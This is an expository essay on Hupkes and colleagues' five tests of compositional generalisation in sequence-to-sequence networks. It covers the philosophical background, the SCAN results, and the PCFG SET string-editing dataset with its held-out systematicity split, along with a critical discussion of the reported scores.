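# Hupkes et al.'s five tests of compositional generalisation in neural networks

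## Compositionality and the dispute over neural networks

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, split one question about neural networks into five. The question was whether a network is compositional: whether it copes with a new sentence by recombining parts and rules learned from old ones, or only by matching it against memorised chunks and surface regularities. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights. Nobody writes a grammar into it, so the answer has to come from experiments, and by 2019 the experiments disagreed. The four authors blamed this partly on the word "compositional", which different researchers took to mean different things. They separated out five properties and designed a test for each:

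- systematicity, the ability to understand new combinations of known parts and rules;
- productivity, the ability to handle sequences longer than any met in training;
- substitutivity, the property that replacing a part by a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged;
- localism, the property that a phrase's meaning comes from its immediate parts, whatever surrounds the phrase;
- overgeneralisation, applying a general rule to a case that the training data mark as an exception.

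Hupkes et al. first ran their five tests of compositional generalisation on PCFG SET, an artificial dataset of nested string-editing instructions. The journal version of their paper came out in 2020.

### The principle of compositionality

The idea of compositionality is much older than neural networks. In the linguist Barbara Partee's 1995 version, the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and of "the way they ...". For example, the meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and the English rule for putting an adjective in front of a noun.

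Written out, this is a single equation. Let F be a rule of syntax that joins expressions a and b into a larger expression, and let m(x) stand for the meaning of x. Then m is compositional if, for every such rule F, there is some operation G on meanings with

m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).

Because the equation requires only "some" G, it sets no limit on what G may be. It also assumes that the rules and the parts have already been decided. The equation holds even for a dictionary that treats every sentence of a language as one atom and lists a meaning beside each, since no sentence has parts and no rule ever applies. Yet a speaker who worked from such a dictionary would not be compositional in the usual sense.

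The dictionary is a crude case of a general result. Janssen (1983), in *Foundations and Applications of Montague Grammar*, treated syntax and meaning as two algebras with a structure-preserving map between them. He proved that one can pair arbitrary expressions with arbitrary meanings without violating the principle of compositionality, if one can freely choose the syntax. Zadrozny, in *On compositional semantics*, reached a similar conclusion by manipulating the meanings instead, and called the standard definition "formally vacuous". He also showed that requiring the meaning functions to come from some restricted class restores the difference between compositional and non-compositional languages.

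Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, objected that Janssen's construction ignores the language's existing grammar and invents a new one. He added a simpler construction with the same effect, which redefines the meaning of each expression a as the pair ⟨a, m(a)⟩, the expression itself together with its old meaning. No two expressions then share a meaning, so swapping synonyms can't cause a problem, and the new assignment is trivially compositional. That diagnosis seems right, and the practical lesson remains that the principle has content only once somebody has fixed a syntax and said what the meanings are.

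The principle of compositionality relates the expressions of a language, such as English or arithmetic, to their meanings. It leaves open whether a person or a network counts as compositional just by giving the right answers for a compositional language, or whether it also matters how they reach them. Hupkes and colleagues raised these questions and concluded that compositional behaviour had to be defined before it could be tested. Their five properties therefore have mixed origins. Systematicity and productivity concern how people acquire and process language, substitutivity and localism concern the mapping from expressions to meanings, and overgeneralisation concerns only learning.

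### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The charge that neural networks lack this ability dates from 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the proposal that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They asked the reader to imagine learning a language by memorising an enormous phrase book. Such a learner could memorise one phrase without another, and so might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No real speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and explained it by shared parts, each making about the same contribution to both sentences. Idioms are not systematic, which is consistent with this explanation, because "kicked" and "bucket" do not contribute their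 usual meanings to "kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic too, so mental representations must also have parts, and that the representations in a connectionist network have no such structure. They concluded that networks could describe at most the hardware on which a symbol-manipulating mind runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn deliberately based their argument on systematicity rather than productivity, because a connectionist can reject the idealisation that people could in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Their argument concerns what an architecture guarantees. They accepted that one can build a symbol system out of network units, but objected that nothing in the connectionist design ensures that a network that understands one sentence will also understand a systematically related one. An experiment on a trained network shows only what that architecture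 learned from its training data.

Many researchers ran such experiments anyway. Bastings and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) and called it inconclusive. Phillips had found in 1998 that networks did not always generalise to new pairs of items, while two later groups had found systematic behaviour in networks trained to predict words.

### Three sequence-to-sequence models

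By the 2010s the debate was mostly about sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one sequence of symbols into another, as in translating English to French. An encoder turns the input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a decoder uses them to produce the output one symbol at a time. Most versions add attention, which computes how much weight to give each part of the input at each output step. Hupkes and colleagues compared three designs, all of which had been used for machine translation.

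LSTMS2S is a recurrent model that uses long short-term memory (LSTM) units. Its encoder reads the input one symbol at a time, in both directions, and updates a running summary at each step. Learned gates in the units control how much of the old summary is kept. The model has to handle nested structure through this sequential process, although attention gives the decoder some freedom to consult the input out of order.

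ConvS2S is a convolutional model in which each layer applies the same small filter to every short run of neighbouring symbols, and a stack of fifteen layers combines the results over increasingly long stretches. Building larger units from adjacent smaller ones seems to give the model an advantage in composition, but distant symbols interact mainly through attention.

The Transformer uses attention instead of recurrence or convolution. In each layer, attention connects every position directly to every other, and the order of the symbols enters only through position codes added to the input. Relating distant symbols is therefore no harder than relating neighbours, but the lack of built-in sequence may be a handicap where neighbours matter.

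### SCAN and the held-out split

Researchers usually evaluate a neural network on an ordinary test set, with examples drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. A held-out split instead reserves a chosen kind of combination or length for the test set. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, showed how much a model's results on the two can differ.

Lake and Baroni's dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands in a tiny fragment of English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, the correct output for "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, which means turn left twice to face backwards, jump, then walk three times. Lake and Baroni trained 180 recurrent network configurations five times each and divided the commands in several ways.

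| What the test set contained | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the "jump" split, the training data included every command built from the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice", and the bare command "jump" made up about a tenth of training presentations. The networks could almost never carry out "jump twice", although knowing "jump" and the rule for "twice" is enough to do so.

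In the random split, networks trained on just 4% of the commands reached about 93% accuracy, which is impressive but weaker evidence of composition than it seems. Even in a split with only 2%, every test command without an "and" or "after" had already appeared in training, eight times on average. The networks mostly had to join familiar chunks, and Lake and Baroni described their method as "mix-and-match".

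The networks did better on "turn left" than on "jump", which also suggests that they had not learned rules, since a rule-based learner would treat the two alike. The action LTURN occurs throughout the training outputs because "walk left" also requires it, whereas JUMP occurred only as the output of "jump" by itself. So the networks did well where the training data had already shown the action in context. Their few mistakes with "turn left" were strange, too: one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni also found that the encoder's vector for "run" lay close to those for "look" and "walk" (similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity of 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so it did not apply what it had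 learned about them to "jump".

One objection is that a learner has little reason to treat a word as a verb like the others if it only ever sees that word alone. Lake and Baroni partly accepted this and added a few composed "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with 8 of these commands and 88.4% with 32. The networks improved gradually, whereas a learner that had found the rule should go abruptly from failure to success. Giving the best network the correct length of each output raised its score from 20.8% to 60.2%, so part of its failure on the length split came from stopping at the wrong point.

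All these figures come from small recurrent networks trained from scratch in 2017, and they do not indicate how today's networks perform. Within a year, Bastings and colleagues disputed that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalisation. The method has lasted, as has the warning that a network can score near-perfectly on an ordinary test set and still fail almost completely on a held-out split of the same data.

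### One word for several abilities

Further experiments did not bring agreement. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula, Baroni and Lake built new SCAN splits in which the networks only had to recombine well-practised words, and found that they generalised considerably but not systematically. Separately, Hupkes and two co-authors had trained networks on nested arithmetic written out in words. Gated recurrent networks handled longer and deeper expressions than any in training, though accuracy soon fell as length grew. Liška and colleagues had networks apply small lookup tables one after another. Of many copies of the same network with different random starting weights, only a very small fraction behaved compositionally.

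Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, compared the SCAN failures with work on grammar by Gulordava and colleagues, who tested whether a recurrent network prefers the right verb form when the subject is far from the verb and the sentence is nonsense. In Italian, the network chose correctly 85.5% of the time and people 88.4%. Networks of much the same type came close to human accuracy on this test of abstract structure but failed almost completely at "jump twice".

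These results are compatible because the experiments tested different abilities, and a network may well have one and lack another. The arithmetic experiments were largely about length and depth, the "jump" split was about new combinations, and the agreement task was about syntax without meaning. Problems arose when researchers treated each result as settling whether networks are compositional. Hupkes and colleagues objected that the earlier artificial datasets each built in some notion of compositionality without tying it to a clearly defined one, and that no single task could cover the whole concept. They attribute the controversy only "in part" to the lack of a shared meaning for the word. Some of it looks like ordinary empirical disagreement, since Linzen and colleagues reported failure on verb agreement and Gulordava's group later reported success on the same kind of task.

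Hupkes et al. present their five tests as an evaluation framework that others can apply to any sequence-to-sequence task. They do not claim to offer a new definition of compositionality, since the properties they test come from existing work in linguistics and philosophy. They also deny that the tests prescribe how models should behave. This matters most for localism, because context often changes what a phrase means in natural language, and a network that scored perfectly on that test might be worse at English as a result. They did not intend the scores to rank architectures. They took their training settings from earlier papers without searching for better ones, and warned that other settings might change the results.

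## Why composition must be isolated from surface regularities, and the dataset built to do it

Hupkes and colleagues thought that training neural networks on a natural language and measuring their performance would do little to settle whether they compose. Modelling English involves much more than composition, so a network could do well or badly for other reasons.

A translation model that does well may have learned how the parts of a sentence combine, or it may have memorised many phrases and picked up heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give the right answer. For example, a program that makes each verb agree with the nearest noun before it would get many English verbs right without analysing sentence structure. Nobody has a complete list of the heuristics that work on English, so nobody can rule them out.

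If a model does badly, it may be unable to learn to compose, or its training data may not have required it to. Training favours correct outputs however the network produces them, so where a heuristic works well enough, there is little pressure to replace it with a rule. A bad result therefore shows only that this model did not learn to compose from this data.

Hupkes and colleagues therefore wanted data in which composition determines every output and memorised chunks and surface cues rarely help. If a model fails on such data, a lack of evidence for composition cannot be the reason, although a held-out split does remove some of that evidence. A model that succeeds has probably used composition, but this inference is weaker because dataset designers can guarantee that composition is present in the data but cannot rule out shortcuts they didn't think of.

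Besides artificial data, the evaluation needs several tests, because no single task can cover the whole concept of compositionality. In an early talk on the project, *The compositionality of neural networks*, Hupkes (2019) listed some of the things that calling a network non-compositional might mean. The network might find different parts or rules from the ones we have in mind, be unable to represent hierarchy, prefer memorising sequences to learning rules, or get the wrong signal from its data, which is not the network's fault. Any of these could produce the same low score.

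Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give similar advice in *Measuring what Matters*, which reviews 445 of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to compare language models. They recommend measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", and testing its components separately if it has any. The phenomenon had components in 61.2% of the benchmarks. They also count realism in a test's favour, which an artificial dataset gives up to get isolation. Natural language may not be composed in the same way as the artificial one, and that possibility is a serious objection to everything that follows.

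### The grammar and the ten functions

PCFG SET is an artificial translation task. Each input is an instruction for editing strings of symbols, and the correct output is the string that results from following it. The inputs come from a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), which is a list of rules for rewriting symbols, each with a probability. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to a symbol whatever stands next to it. If S stands for a complete instruction and X for a string, the rules are:

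- S becomes a unary function followed by S, or a binary function followed by S , S, or just X;
- X becomes X X, or a single symbol such as A, B or A1.

A unary function takes one argument, and a binary function takes two, separated by a comma. Since S can expand into something that contains S, instructions can nest inside one another to any depth, and the grammar generates infinitely many inputs. The grammar needs no brackets, because the number of arguments each function takes determines where every argument ends.

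The dataset has six unary functions and four binary ones. In the definitions, x₁ … xₙ is a string of n symbols, and **x** and **y** are whole strings.

| Function | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| copy | x₁ … xₙ → x₁ … xₙ | copy A B C D → A B C D |
| reverse | x₁ … xₙ → xₙ … x₁ | reverse A B C D → D C B A |
| shift | x₁ … xₙ → x₂ … xₙ x₁ | shift A B C D → B C D A |
| swap | x₁ … xₙ → xₙ x₂ … xₙ₋₁ x₁ | swap A B C D → D B C A |
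| repeat | x₁ … xₙ → x₁ … xₙ x₁ … xₙ | repeat A B C D → A B C D A B C D |
| echo | x₁ … xₙ → x₁ … xₙ xₙ | echo A B C D → A B C D D |
| append | **x** , **y** → **x** **y** | append A B , C D → A B C D |
| prepend | **x** , **y** → **y** **x** | prepend A B , C D → C D A B |
| remove_first | **x** , **y** → **y** | remove_first A B , C D → C D |
| remove_second | **x** , **y** → **x** | remove_second A B , C D → A B |

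Take the input "append swap F G H , repeat I J". One can work out its output from the inside:

1. "append" is binary, and its two arguments are "swap F G H" and "repeat I J".
2. "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols of its string, so F G H becomes H G F.
3. "repeat" writes its string twice, so I J becomes I J I J.
4. "append" puts the second result after the first, which gives H G F I J I J.

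PCFG SET has the fixed syntax and meanings that the principle of compositionality requires. The meaning of an instruction is its output string. For instance, the meaning of "append a , b" is the meaning of a followed by the meaning of b. Meaning depends on structure as well as vocabulary, so "echo reverse A B C" gives C B A A, while "reverse echo A B C" gives C C B A. Every function does the same thing wherever it occurs, so the language has no equivalent of idioms or irregular verbs.

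The functions also work on any string, so a model that has learned "reverse" can in principle reverse a string it has never seen. In the lookup-table task of Liška and colleagues, by contrast, a model had to learn every entry of every table, because the entries were unrelated.

Some of the functions are easy to confuse, however. *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2021) gives the example of "echo", which differs from "copy" only in repeating the last symbol. "Swap" and "reverse" give the same result on any string of three symbols, including F G H above, and "shift" also matches them on two symbols, so all three can be told apart only on longer strings.

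### What the safeguards block

Generating a dataset from a grammar does not by itself prevent memorisation. SCAN was also generated from a grammar, but its vocabulary was so small that networks could do very well on a random split by joining familiar chunks. Hupkes and colleagues took several steps to keep this strategy from working in PCFG SET.

Hupkes et al. used an alphabet of 520 string symbols. This allows 270,400 strings of two symbols and over 140 million of three, so any one of these strings is unlikely to recur often enough to be worth memorising. They generated about 100,000 distinct input-output pairs, so no test input appears in training and a model can't look up the answer.

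Hupkes et al. also made sure that no argument string occurs twice. A model may learn in training that "reverse" turns K B D into D B K, but that fact will never be useful again. This seems the most important safeguard, because it stops networks from reusing memorised pieces, as they could in SCAN. It does not cover shorter fragments inside the strings, so for those they relied on the size of the alphabet.

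The strings in the inputs have at most five symbols, probably to keep the difficulty of copying from dominating the results, since long strings are hard for a network whether or not it composes. Intermediate results can still be longer, because "repeat" doubles its string. So the limit removes a confounding difficulty more than a shortcut, and it may even create a shortcut. A model can do well with a version of "reverse" that works only on strings of up to five symbols, and when Hupkes et al. later tried longer arguments, the accuracy of LSTMS2S dropped straight to zero.

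Finally, Hupkes et al. matched the lengths of the inputs and the depths of their syntax trees to English text from WMT 2017, a large collection used for machine translation. In outline, they used a parser to measure the length and depth of each English sentence, and generated a large sample of PCFG SET inputs with random rule probabilities. They sorted both collections into bins by length and depth, then drew PCFG SET inputs from each bin in proportion to the number of English sentences in it. They estimated the rule probabilities that best fitted this sample and used them to generate new data, repeating the matching if necessary.

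The resulting training inputs have between 3 and 71 words and symbols, with an average of 18.4, and between 1 and 35 functions, with an average of 5.2. A model therefore can't get a high score by handling only the simplest instructions. But long inputs are rare, as they are in English, so models get less training on them. When accuracy falls on long inputs, this is one of several possible causes.

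### Training and ordinary accuracy

Hupkes and colleagues used 85% of the pairs for training, 10% as an ordinary test set, and the remaining 5% for validation, to choose the best version of each model. They trained LSTMS2S, ConvS2S and the Transformer for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) or until the models stopped improving. They trained each model three times, with different starting weights and a different order of examples each time. They took the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as layer sizes and learning rates) from earlier work instead of searching for the best ones. LSTMS2S had two layers of 512 units, which had worked well for translating English into German.

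Hupkes et al. measured sequence accuracy, the share of outputs that match the target in every symbol, so one wrong symbol makes even a long output incorrect.

| Model | Accuracy on the ordinary test set |
|---|---|
| LSTMS2S | 0.79 |
| ConvS2S | 0.85 |
| Transformer | 0.92 |

The standard deviation over the three runs was 0.01 for each model, and the differences between the models were statistically significant. Hupkes et al. called the Transformer's score surprisingly high.

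All three models were almost perfect on short, shallow inputs and got worse as length, depth and the number of functions increased. They made practically no mistakes on inputs with a single function. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline, which here shows that the models had learned what each function does to a short string. The errors on longer instructions don't tell us whether the models struggled to compose functions or just to produce a long output without a slip.

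To find out which functions were hardest, Hupkes et al. put each function in turn in front of the same set of complex inputs. Putting "echo" or "reverse" in front of the worked example above, for instance, gives two inputs that differ only in their outermost function. The three models ranked the functions similarly, mostly for reasons unrelated to architecture. "Append" and "prepend" are harder than "remove_first" and "remove_second" because a model must write out two arguments instead of one. "Repeat" is hard because its output is twice as long as its input. The main exception was "reverse", which was difficult for LSTMS2S and ConvS2S but no harder for the Transformer than "echo", "swap" or "shift". Hupkes et al. attribute this to architecture, since LSTMS2S processes symbols in order and ConvS2S processes them in neighbouring groups, while the Transformer doesn't have to do either.

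Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) later found a similar pattern in *Circuit Compositions*, where they trained a Transformer of about 58 million parameters on the official PCFG SET data. Its accuracy was above 95% on every unary function and between 83% and 99% on the binary ones, and was lowest on "prepend" and "append".

Hupkes and colleagues note that a deeper LSTM or a transformer with more attention heads might behave differently, so the original scores are not a ranking of architectures. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) later reported higher scores on two held-out splits from longer training alone, which justified the caution. Like the SCAN figures, all these scores come from small models trained from scratch, and they don't show how today's networks would perform.

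### Whether a high score requires composition

Hupkes and colleagues designed PCFG SET so that a model could do well only by composing, but they concluded from their results that they had not quite succeeded. Accuracy fell sharply on a held-out split with pairs of functions that had never appeared together in training. A model that had learned ten separate functions and could apply them in any order should not have lost accuracy on these pairs. They wrote that, "despite our careful data design", high scores did not necessarily mean that the models represented the system behind the data.

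They suggest chunking as the explanation. If "repeat copy" appears often enough, a model may learn it as a single operation. Given "repeat copy swap echo X", it could then apply two familiar pairs instead of four functions, without losing accuracy on the ordinary test set.

The measures against memorisation all concern the strings, so a model can still learn pairs of functions as units, and the training data gives it plenty of examples. There are only ten functions, which make 100 ordered pairs. The training set has about 85,000 inputs with an average of 5.2 functions each, and these contain some 350,000 cases of one function acting directly on the result of another. That is around 3,500 examples per pair on average.

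*Faith and Fate* (2023) found similar evidence from other tasks. When Transformers answered multi-step problems correctly, the partial computations involved had appeared more often in the training data than when they answered incorrectly. This is only a correlation, and common computations may also be easier, but we would expect it if models reuse chunks.

A model that worked in chunks would still be recombining parts according to rules. Hupkes and colleagues argue that any model that handles inputs outside its training data must do this in some form. They are interested in whether the model's parts and rules are the ones that underlie the data. On this view, a high score on PCFG SET is good evidence that a model recombines parts, but much weaker evidence that it has learned each function separately.

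Success on a compositional task may not require learning its rules at all. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied a two-step task with three input symbols and the output f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ and f₂ are random tables. A learner can succeed by detecting that two fragments, say (a, b) and (c, d), have led to the same output whenever the same third symbol followed them. It can then substitute one for the other in a new input. This definition of pattern matching is narrower and more exact than the usual one.

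Chang and Park's group proved how many examples such a learner needs. Let n be the number of different symbols and k the number of shared contexts the learner requires before it treats two fragments as equivalent. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors, about n^c random training examples are enough for perfect accuracy on new combinations of familiar steps, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

There are n³ possible inputs, so the learner needs a shrinking share of them as n grows. In experiments with Transformers, the measured exponent was 2.26, close to the 2.25 the formula gives for k = 2. With 50 symbols, accuracy on new combinations jumped from failure to complete success at around 20,000 training examples, out of roughly 61,000 possible combinations. Accuracy on inputs that substitution could not reach stayed at chance. So a model can reach near-perfect accuracy on an ordinary test set by pattern matching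 alone, even when the task is compositional.

This defeats the general premise, but it is less of a problem for PCFG SET. Substitution depends on seeing two fragments in otherwise identical inputs, and PCFG SET guards against it by never repeating argument strings, which leaves few such comparisons. A model that reverses a new string correctly must have learned something about positions that doesn't depend on the symbols.

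PCFG SET can't remove all other regularities. Chang and colleagues complain that common test set-ups let models succeed in several ways, including by exploiting algebraic properties of the functions, and PCFG SET's functions have many such properties. Two "reverse" functions in a row cancel out, as do two "swap" functions. "Remove_first" makes its whole first argument irrelevant, however many functions that argument contains. A model that exploits these properties gets the right answer without carrying out every step. One could call this a shortcut or a sensible use of the rules, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two.

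There is also some evidence in the models' favour. Mondorf and colleagues searched their Transformer for each function's circuit, a small set of internal components that reproduces the model's behaviour on that function by itself. The circuits partly overlapped, and the "copy" circuit was largely contained in the others, which makes sense because most of the functions involve copying. The circuits were also specialised. On "swap" instructions, the "copy" circuit's agreement with the full model was 0.64 out of 1 over the whole output, but only 0.01 on the symbols where swapping and copying give different results.

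When they merged the circuits for "repeat" and "reverse", the combination performed "echo" with 78% accuracy, although neither circuit could do so alone. They take this to suggest "some degree of modularity", but it is an odd kind, because no sequence of "repeat" and "reverse" produces "echo". And because they identified each circuit from examples of a single operation, the results don't show whether the model uses the same components when it applies four functions in a row.

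## Systematicity: new combinations of known parts

Systematicity is the ability to understand new combinations of known parts and rules. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, gives the example that anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Here the parts are the words, and the rule is the English one for putting an adjective before a noun.

Productivity also depends on recombining known parts, but it concerns sentences longer than those a learner has seen. "Brown cat" is no longer than "brown dog", so a learner could combine colours and animals systematically and still fail on every longer sentence. Hupkes and colleagues say systematicity is easier to establish, because an experimenter can check whether somebody understands a particular new combination, while nobody can prove that a language contains infinitely many sentences. A language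 might also be productive without being systematic. Baroni cites the linguist Hockett, who imagined an early stage of language in which speakers made new expressions by blending old ones in inconsistent ways, without analysing them into parts.

Philosophers dispute how systematic people are. Szabó doubts that understanding "red car" and "tall building" is enough to understand "red building" and "tall car", since one might not know which parts of a building have to be red, or how to compare cars by height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". It also cites Johnson's objection that calling a language systematic presupposes a natural way of sorting all its expressions into non-overlapping categories.

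PCFG SET's grammar sorts the functions into unary and binary, and every function works on every string. Any new combination that the grammar allows therefore has exactly one correct output, which isn't guaranteed when researchers test systematicity in translation.

### Recombination and similarity

Hupkes and colleagues go too far in holding that any model that generalises must be recombining something. A learner could store every training example whole and, given something new, return the answer that went with the most similar stored example. After seeing enough apples and pears, it would classify most new ones correctly without recombining anything. Baroni likewise mentions similarity-based reasoning about concepts as a kind of generalisation that probably doesn't use systematic rules.

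On PCFG SET, however, this learner would score close to zero. Suppose it has stored "reverse A B C" with the output C B A, and now receives "reverse A B D". The nearest stored example gives C B A, but the correct output is D B A. Because no argument string occurs twice in the dataset, nearly every test input needs an output the learner has never seen. It could do better by separating the stored example's pattern from its symbols and filling in the new ones, but that is already a form of recombination.

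So the claim holds for PCFG SET, but only because "recombining" is broad enough to cover both a learner that copies symbols into a memorised template and one that has mastered all ten functions.

Networks can also generalise using similarity between single words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes systematicity with the example that if you know what "the kitten sleeps" means, and that "kitten" and "puppy" are related in the relevant ways, you know what "the puppy sleeps" means. It notes that compositionality would explain this ability, but that the ability alone does not entail compositionality. A network could do the same by giving the two words similar vectors, so that what it had learned about one carried over to the other. The SCAN networks had not done this for "jump".

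This kind of generalisation comes in degrees, because a new word can be more or less like the old ones, whereas a rule applies in the same way to everything of the right type.

### Four held-out pairs

To find out which parts a model uses, Hupkes and colleagues looked for combinations that were absent from training but plausible given the rest of the data. They chose four pairs of adjacent functions: "swap repeat", "append remove_second", "repeat remove_second" and "append swap". They redistributed the data so that no training input contained any of these pairs and every test input contained at least one. This gave about 82,000 training and 10,000 test examples.

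The models still saw all four functions in training, in many combinations. Two functions from a held-out pair could occur in the same input, as long as they were not next to each other. For example, "reverse repeat remove_second A B , C D" could not appear in training, but "repeat reverse remove_second A B , C D" could. This makes the test fairer than the "jump" split of SCAN, where the networks saw "jump" only by itself.

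Hupkes et al. then retrained the models and measured their sequence accuracy.

| Held-out pair | LSTMS2S | ConvS2S | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| swap repeat | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| append remove_second | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| repeat remove_second | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| append swap | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| All test inputs | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Relative drop from the ordinary test | 33% | 34% | 22% |

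The Transformer did best on every pair in these 2019 experiments. Its overall lead was statistically significant, but the difference between LSTMS2S and ConvS2S was not.

LSTMS2S scored 0.79 on the ordinary test and 0.53 here. If the two sets of inputs were equally hard apart from the held-out pair, and errors on the pair were independent of other errors, the ratio of these scores would be the rate at which LSTMS2S handled the pair itself correctly, about 67%. The corresponding figures are 66% for ConvS2S and 78% for the Transformer. So the models were well short of systematic, but they did not fail almost completely, as the SCAN networks did on "jump twice".

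### One rule for every pair

A thought experiment shows how chunking, the explanation Hupkes and colleagues prefer, could produce a high score on the ordinary test and a much lower score on the held-out pairs.

Imagine a learner that has one rule for each of the 100 ordered pairs of functions. Its rule for "swap repeat" on a string of three symbols would be

x₁ x₂ x₃ → x₃ x₂ x₃ x₁ x₂ x₁,

so "swap repeat A B C" gives C B C A B A. One could learn this rule from examples without ever noticing that it consists of writing the string twice and then exchanging the first and last symbols.

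Suppose, for simplicity, that the inputs contain only unary functions. The learner groups the functions in twos from the left and applies the groups from the inside out. If the number of functions is odd, the last one acts directly on the string, so the learner also needs a rule for each function on its own, but only for the short strings that occur in the inputs. The ordinary training set contains thousands of examples of a typical pair, which is plenty for learning all these rules, so the learner could get a perfect score on the ordinary test.

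If "swap repeat" is removed from the training data, the learner has no rule for "swap repeat A B C". It has seen "swap" thousands of times, but mostly in combinations that have their own rules, such as "swap echo" and "reverse swap". It could try applying "repeat" first and then "swap", but "repeat" can produce a string of up to ten symbols, and the learner's separate rule for "swap" covers only strings of up to five. A learner that could always apply the functions one at a time would be systematic.

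A model that chunks functions into pairs would not fail on every test input, though. Given "reverse swap repeat echo A B C", it would use its rules for "reverse swap" and "repeat echo", so it wouldn't need the missing rule for "swap repeat". We would therefore expect chunking to produce scores between zero and the ordinary accuracy. We would expect the same from a model that has learned the separate functions imperfectly, so the averages alone can't distinguish the two. Comparing inputs where a different grouping avoids the held-out pair with inputs where none does, such as "swap repeat A B C", would help.

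The imaginary pair learner does far more than memorise, since rote memory would get nothing right even on the ordinary test. It can apply its rules to strings it has never seen and chain them in new orders, but it cannot use what it knows about "swap" with a new partner. It resembles a person who has learned "brown dog" and "black cat" as if each were a single word. That person could use both in many new sentences but would not understand "brown cat".

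The actual chunks could be larger or cover only the most common combinations, and Hupkes and colleagues don't claim that their models store exactly 100 rules. They accept that chunking can make processing easier and isn't necessarily a bad strategy, but they argue that a model should also represent each function separately, because that function may be useful elsewhere. They find further evidence of chunking in their localism test, where they make the models work through an instruction step by step.

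### Other reasons for the drop

Hupkes and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation. Removing the four pairs from training makes the functions in them slightly rarer, so the models may have learned those functions less well.

This probably accounts for little of the drop. On average, each of the four functions appears in 39% of the ordinary training inputs, or about 33,000 of them. Even if all 10,000 test inputs had contained a given function, over 20,000 training inputs would still include it. If the functions were too rare, the models trained on the reduced data should be worse at "swap" in every combination, whereas chunking should cause trouble mainly with the held-out pairs. Testing those models on familiar pairs would show which explanation is right.

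*The Devil is in the Detail* later reported 96% on this split for a Transformer with different training settings. The data must therefore contain enough examples of all four functions, and neither the data nor the Transformer architecture forces a model to rely on chunks.

Length may matter more, because an input with more functions is more likely to include a held-out pair. If all 100 pairs were equally common, an input with two functions would have a 4% chance of containing one of the four held-out pairs, and an input with ten functions would have a chance of about 31%. The inputs in the systematicity test are therefore probably longer on average than those in the ordinary test. Since the models' accuracy falls with length anyway, length alone may explain some of the drop. Comparing the two tests on inputs of equal length would show how much.

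Another weakness is that Hupkes et al. used the same four pairs in every run, to limit the number of things that changed. Their small standard deviations, from 0.00 to 0.03, therefore show only that retraining makes little difference to the scores. Different pairs might change the scores much more. The Transformer scored 0.53 on "swap repeat" and 0.80 on "repeat remove_second", a wider gap than that between the best and worst models overall. If we treat the four pairs as a random sample from the 100, the differences among them imply a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.06 in each model's average.

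The four held-out pairs also use only four of the ten functions. Some of the variation is unrelated to systematicity, because some functions are harder than others in any combination. This may be why "repeat remove_second" was so much easier than "swap repeat".

I would trust the general finding, that accuracy falls when familiar functions meet in unfamiliar pairs, much more than the exact scores.

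### Degrees of systematicity

Much of the older literature treats systematicity as a matter of degree. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, distinguished three levels by how much the test sentences differ from the training sentences.

- At the weak level, a network handles new sentences of a familiar structure, but every word has already appeared in training in every position it can occupy.
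- At the quasi-systematic level, it also handles sentences inside other sentences. It can process "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if it has already met "Tom" as the object of a simple sentence, such as "Jane saw Tom".
- At the strong level, it handles words in positions where they never appeared in training.

Hadley argued that people reach the strong level. For example, a child who is told "this is an otter" may soon say "this otter is chasing the other one", although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence. His 1994 article kept the three levels. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, describe the strong level in that article as also covering sentences with embedded clauses, which the 1992 definition did not require.

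Hadley used these levels to argue that some apparent successes were limited. St. John and McClelland had trained a network on 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences built from ten nouns and ten verbs, and it interpreted 97% of the remaining 250 correctly. Hadley pointed out that each noun fills a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. The network would have missed a noun in that position during training only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if the researchers picked the test sentences at random. The network had therefore shown only weak systematicity.

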